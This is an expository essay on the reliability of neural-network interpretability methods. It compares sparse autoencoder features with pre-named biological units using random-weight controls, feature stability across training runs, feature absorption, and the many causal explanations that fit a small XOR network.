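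In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to emotion, because the researchers had tested a great many places without correcting for the number of tests. (They did this on purpose, as a warning.)

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that methods for studying neural networks produce similar artefacts. They randomised all the weights of BERT, an early language model, and ran it on 300 sentences from film reviews. A probe trained on the activations still predicted the sentiment of held-out sentences better than chance. They also cite earlier work in which saliency maps, a form of attribution, still looked plausible after researchers randomised a network's weights.

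The probe can succeed because even a random network turns different words into different activations, which can preserve the difference between "wonderful" and "dreadful". Its success shows that sentiment can be read from the activations, but not that BERT had learned anything about sentiment.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran the same kind of check on sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They used Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In some copies, they replaced every weight with random noise that had the same average and spread as the original weights. They trained autoencoders on the trained and random copies, had a language model describe 100 features from each autoencoder, and scored how well the descriptions predicted which words activated each feature.

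In the larger models, the scores for trained and random copies were similar. A further control gave each word a fresh random input every time it appeared, which destroyed the link between words and activations. Its scores were close to chance, so the scores do depend on that link, but they apparently don't show whether the network has learned anything.

Heap and colleagues did find one difference between the trained and random models. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of words, while features in the random models mostly kept responding to one or a few. A feature that is active only on the word "Tuesday" is easy to describe accurately, but an accurate description isn't evidence that the model learned a computation.

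Korznikov and colleagues tested whether autoencoders find the right features when the true features are known. They generated artificial activations from 3,200 directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 directions active in each sample, and tried four autoencoder designs. When some directions were much more common than others, as is likely in real language, all four designs explained about 71% of the variation in the activations. But the best design found only 43% of the true directions, and the other three found 7–9%, almost all of them common ones. When every direction was equally common, the best design found 99.9%.

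They also trained autoencoders on real language models while keeping part of each autoencoder random. These scored about as well as fully trained ones, with 0.87 against 0.90 for description accuracy, 0.69 against 0.72 for predicting a concept from a single feature, and 0.73 against 0.72 for RAVEL edits.

Those figures understate how much the features learn in training. The version that came closest to full training on descriptions and edits had directions that started at random but could move, as long as they kept a cosine of at least 0.8 with their starting positions. (The cosine measures similarity, with 1 for the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones.) Within this limit, a direction can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with a useful direction it was unrelated to at first, whereas two random directions in Gemma 2 2B, the model used most, typically have a cosine of about 0.02. When the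 directions couldn't move, the edit score was between 0.57 and 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 after full training.

So the experiment shows that the usual scores are too easy to achieve, and Korznikov and colleagues themselves call it a critique of evaluation methods and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". (SAE is short for sparse autoencoder.)

*The Dead Salmons* proposes applying each method to randomised copies of the network and keeping only findings that stand out from the results on those copies. For probes, this removed some false findings and made the remaining effects much smaller. Méloux and colleagues call this test a very low bar.

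Comparing a named unit with its untrained version serves the same purpose, because it separates what training added from what the ontology supplied.

### Missing the concept, or catching too much

A feature's description can be accurate for the passages that activate it, even if the feature fails to activate on other passages that fit the description. Paulo and Belrose (2025) mention a known case of this, called feature absorption, in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. An autoencoder may have one feature for words that start with L and another for "lion". On the word "lion", the specific feature may activate instead of the general one, so someone using the general feature to find every word starting with L would miss "lion".

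More training data doesn't reliably reduce absorption. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on between 5 million and 500 million tokens. Those trained on less data often had less absorption than those trained on the most.

Absorption is a failure of tracking. A feature can also be impure, meaning that it carries information about other things. The accuracy of descriptions is some evidence of purity, because the test includes passages where the feature is only weakly active, and the score would be lower if half of those had nothing to do with the description. But the test covers only whether a feature is active, so it wouldn't detect information that could still leak through the feature's exact value, as it did with the "black wing" unit.

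RAVEL tests purity more directly, because half of its score depends on whether an edit leaves the other attributes unchanged. But the edits use a set of features chosen by training, so a good score doesn't show that any single feature is pure.

Even when named units are trained on labels, they can encode information beyond the concepts they are named for, as research on leakage shows. For units trained only on the network's final output, such as DrugCell's, one could test for this by training a probe to predict cell division from the activations of the "DNA repair" group, then checking whether it predicts better than the state of DNA repair alone would allow. Post-hoc methods are therefore useful for checking named units as well as for replacing them.

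### The same data, different features

Paulo and Belrose tested the stability of features by training two sparse autoencoders on the same layer of Pythia 160M. Both received the same data in the same order, and only their random starting weights differed. Each had 32,768 features. An algorithm paired each feature with a partner in the other autoencoder to maximize the average cosine similarity between partners.

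Features were matched twice, once using the weights that determine when a feature is active and once using the directions that rebuild the activations. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each match. Only 42% of the features were shared, and only 30% were in Llama 3 8B, a larger model whose autoencoders had about 131,000 features.

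Training more autoencoders reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine on Pythia 160M, about 35% of the features in each still had no match in any of the other eight. Some of the unmatched features had good descriptions. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1. The feature paired with it in another autoencoder responded to characters inside longer words. A clear description is therefore poor evidence that a second run would find the same feature.

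The result depends on the autoencoder's design, and an older type was more stable. Earlier studies of small autoencoders had found more than 90% of features shared. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a useful way of dividing up a network's activations, not a complete list of what the network "truly" uses.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 that differed only in their random start, and found that features reappeared about 75% of the time on average. This isn't directly comparable with the 42% from Pythia, because they used another language model, half as many features, and a looser matching rule that compared only the features' directions. The average also combines many features that reappeared in nearly every run with a smaller group that reappeared in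 almost none.

The features that did not return also mattered less. Gerasimov and colleagues switched off a set of stable features and, separately, four times as many unstable ones, because unstable features are active less often. Removing the stable features did far more damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. The unstable features tended to respond to superficial patterns. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of their descriptions, compared with 11.3% for stable features.

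Instability may also be partly a matter of how a run divides up the same information. Suppose one run finds three features that point along the three axes of a room. Another run finds these directions:

(2/3, 2/3, −1/3), (2/3, −1/3, 2/3), (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3)

These three are also perpendicular to each other, and adding and subtracting them can reach every point in the room. But none has a cosine above 0.67 with any axis, so under a threshold of 0.7 the two runs would share no features. Gerasimov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2, where the individual unstable features didn't reappear but the space they covered together largely did.

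This is a good reply to the claim that unstable features are noise, but it doesn't make their names reliable. If only the whole group is reproducible, a description of one member describes an arbitrary choice.

### Does more data or better training help?

Ghosh and colleagues compared autoencoders trained on small amounts of data with a reference autoencoder trained on 500 million tokens. In one series on Gemma 2 2B, 2% of features strictly matched the reference autoencoder's after 5 million tokens, and 29% did after 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference autoencoder's at 5 million tokens, so checking reconstruction alone would not have revealed that 98% of the features lacked a strict match.

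They also prove that two autoencoders trained on enough data converge on the same features, provided that all the best solutions contain the same features and training finds one of those solutions. Whether the first condition holds is the same identifiability problem that affects named units.

Several methods from 2026 improve stability:

- Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from many runs, removed duplicates, and started a new autoencoder from the ones most likely to recur. After brief further training, it explained nearly as much variation as a standard one.
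- *Aligned Training* (2026) ties the weights that activate each feature to the direction that rebuilds it. Autoencoders trained this way on Gemma 2 2B were more alike across random starts.
- Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, calculate the feature activations by a separate optimisation for each sample. They report that directions were 17.6% more consistent across runs than the average of six existing designs, and activations 35.9% more consistent.

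*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that even where the directions are fairly stable, the activations often aren't. It calls an autoencoder identifiable only if both agree between runs, apart from order and sign. This requirement is close to the stability test for a named unit.

Some results can be stable even when the features aren't. *PhysSAE* (2026) examined networks trained to solve equations from physics. Matched features from different autoencoder runs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.35, but the measure of how narrowly causal effects were localised stayed stable when the physics networks were retrained. A researcher may be able to trust such a measure without trusting the name of any one feature.

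A named unit such as "DNA repair" is in the same place in every replicate, but it may not compute the same thing in each. The fixed name makes this easy to leave unchecked. The replicate studies of P-NET and DTox, for instance, compared only importance scores. Sparse autoencoder features have no names to match, so researchers had to compare the features' weights. As a result, they know more about how stable their features are than biologists know about the stability of named units' activations.

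### One small network, 45,543 explanations

Interventions test causes and not just correlations, so they might seem to settle what a network computes. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they do, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

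There are several ways to build XOR from simpler steps. Two of them are:

| A | B | A or B | not both | A and not B | B and not A | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To check whether exactly one of A and B is true, a network could compute "A or B" and "not both A and B", then require both results to be true. It could instead compute "A and not B" and "B and not A", then require at least one to be true. The intermediate steps are different, so at most one of these descriptions should fit a given set of hidden units.

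To test a candidate, Méloux and colleagues chose units to represent each of its intermediate steps. They ran the network on one input, replaced those units' activations with their values from another input, and checked whether the output changed as the candidate predicted. Both candidates passed perfectly, and between them they fitted the network in 159 different ways.

The researchers then worked in the opposite direction and looked for circuits, parts of the network that can do the whole task alone. They found 85 that computed XOR without error. On average, each circuit's units could be consistently read as logical steps in about 536 ways, giving 45,543 readings in total.

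These totals overstate the disagreement somewhat, because two circuits that differ by a single connection count as separate explanations. But the two candidates for XOR are different algorithms, and both passed the strictest available test. Selecting only the smallest circuits still left more than one candidate.

As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training on several logical tasks at once reduced the number, though only up to about four tasks. Méloux and colleagues admit that language models may behave differently from such small networks. But the problem isn't confined to simple logical tasks, since they also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

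Redundancy also makes interventions harder to interpret in big networks. *The Dead Salmons* describes a "hydra effect", in which disabling a component that seemed important hardly changes the output because other components take over its role.

Whether it matters that more than one explanation fits depends on what the explanation is for. An engineer who wants a language model to stop mentioning a topic can try an edit and keep it if it works, even if another edit would have worked too. But a biologist is using the network to learn about a cell. If one explanation places the damage in pathway A and another places it in pathway B, the biologist would choose a different experiment depending on which explanation they followed, and may spend a year on one that turns out to be useless.

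The ontology gives named units an advantage over features found after training. A post-hoc explanation has to establish both where a concept is represented and what the units there compute. The mask specifies the one group of units that is supposed to represent DNA repair and limits which genes that group can use. It doesn't determine what the group computes from those genes, and in the 2026 teacher–student preprint, training didn't recover that computation.

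### A comparison on one task

Showing which approach works better requires testing both on the same task. Fortelny and Bock did this with the T cell data from their dropout experiments. Besides their named network, they trained ordinary neural networks and other standard classifiers (random forests, elastic nets and support vector machines). All of them predicted well, but the best ordinary neural network needed 151 times as many connections as the named one.

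The explanations barely overlapped. The named network's explanation included NF-κB and several MAP kinases, proteins with a known role in T cells. None of these proteins appeared in the explanations from the other methods, which Fortelny and Bock read from the weights those methods gave to the input genes.

Fortelny and Bock consider this reassuring, with good reason. Cells often activate such proteins by modifying them, without making more of the corresponding RNA. The data are RNA measurements, so a method that looks only at each protein's own gene finds little. The named network can infer a protein's activity from the genes that protein controls.

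But the list of genes that NF-κB controls came from a database. A researcher could use the same database with an ordinary model, by taking the model's highest-scoring genes and looking up which proteins control them. If NF-κB ranked first there too, the result would be due to the database and not to the hidden units.

In the DrugCell study, the named network also compared favourably with a standard analysis of gene activity, but only for paclitaxel. Claborne and colleagues found that enriched terms from ordinary networks can be unstable, but they didn't train a named network on the same data.

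None of these comparisons checked a hidden unit against a measurement of the process it is supposed to represent. A simulated cell would allow this check because its pathway activity is known. Researchers could train a named network and an ordinary one on the same simulated growth data, apply a sparse autoencoder or pathway enrichment to the ordinary one, and count how many true pathway activities each approach recovered. They should also test an untrained copy of each network, given the random BERT result.

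### A name before the evidence or after it

When a designer labels a unit "DNA repair" before training, the label is a prediction about what the unit will represent. A biologist can test it by measuring DNA repair in new strains and comparing the results with the unit's activity, and may find that the label is wrong. A sparse autoencoder's feature has no label to test until someone has seen what activates it and named it.

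The difference matters most when there are many features to choose from. Suppose a feature with no connection to sarcasm has a 1 in 1,000 chance of separating the sarcastic sentences from the sincere ones in a small sample. An autoencoder with 73,728 features, the number Korznikov and colleagues used for Gemma 2 2B, would contain about 74 that seem to detect sarcasm by chance. If a unit was named "sarcasm" in advance, only that unit is tested, so the chance of a false match stays at 1 in 1,000.

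New data largely removes this problem. If the researcher tests the 74 features on fresh sentences, and each again has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing by luck, she should expect fewer than one to pass that way. Automatic descriptions are already tested like this. Korznikov and colleagues had a language model write each description from up to 15 passages, then scored it on 100 sequences, half of which activated the feature. Once written, a description is as open to refutation as the label "DNA repair".

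Retesting on new data can't filter out matches that are real but trivial. A random direction may correlate with a topic because it correlates with the topic's words, and it will pass every retest, so random controls are still needed.

Names given in advance have their own danger, which is that nobody tests them. The wiring diagram looks like an explanation as soon as the designer has copied it from the database. A name that doesn't fit is also easy to reinterpret. Kuenzi and colleagues, for example, took "insulin secretion in response to glucose" as a hint about sugar metabolism in general. Their guess led to a successful experiment, but a name hardly counts as a prediction if its meaning can change after the result is known.

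Post-hoc methods can also find features that no curator would think to list in an ontology, such as abbreviated country names in Supreme Court citations. This could matter more in biology, where much is still unknown and therefore missing from the ontology. expiMap combines the two approaches by adding free units to named ones, but the free units still have to be named after training.

### The two approaches against the four tests

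Named units aren't more trustworthy as a class. Their claimed meanings are clearer from the start, but in biology most of those claims have never been tested against evidence that could refute them. Features found after training have been tested more, partly because text is much easier to check than cells, and the results are mixed. Named units with labels for each concept differ enough from those without that the two have separate columns in the table. "Untested" means that none of the studies behind the column ran the test.

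| Test | Named units, trained on outputs alone | Named units, trained on concept labels | Features found after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking | Partly shown: most DrugCell subsystems could predict summed protein signals, but students in the 2026 preprint didn't recover known pathway activations | Shown, for inputs like the training data and concepts as the labels define them | Partly shown: descriptions predict activations well, but also in the random networks of Heap and colleagues |
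| Purity | Untested | Failed in many designs because of leakage | Partly shown: edits can leave other attributes alone, but they use many features at once |
| Stability | Untested for activations; importance scores range from fairly stable to nearly reversed | Partly shown: concept errors hardly vary between runs, but leakage might | Partly shown: 30% to 42% of features shared in Paulo and Belrose, with an average recurrence of 75% in Gerasimov and colleagues |
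| Intervention | Untested against a living cell | Partly shown: correcting a concept often improves the prediction, but this differs from changing the real thing | Partly shown: edits change the intended attribute, but partly random autoencoders do almost as well in Korznikov and colleagues |
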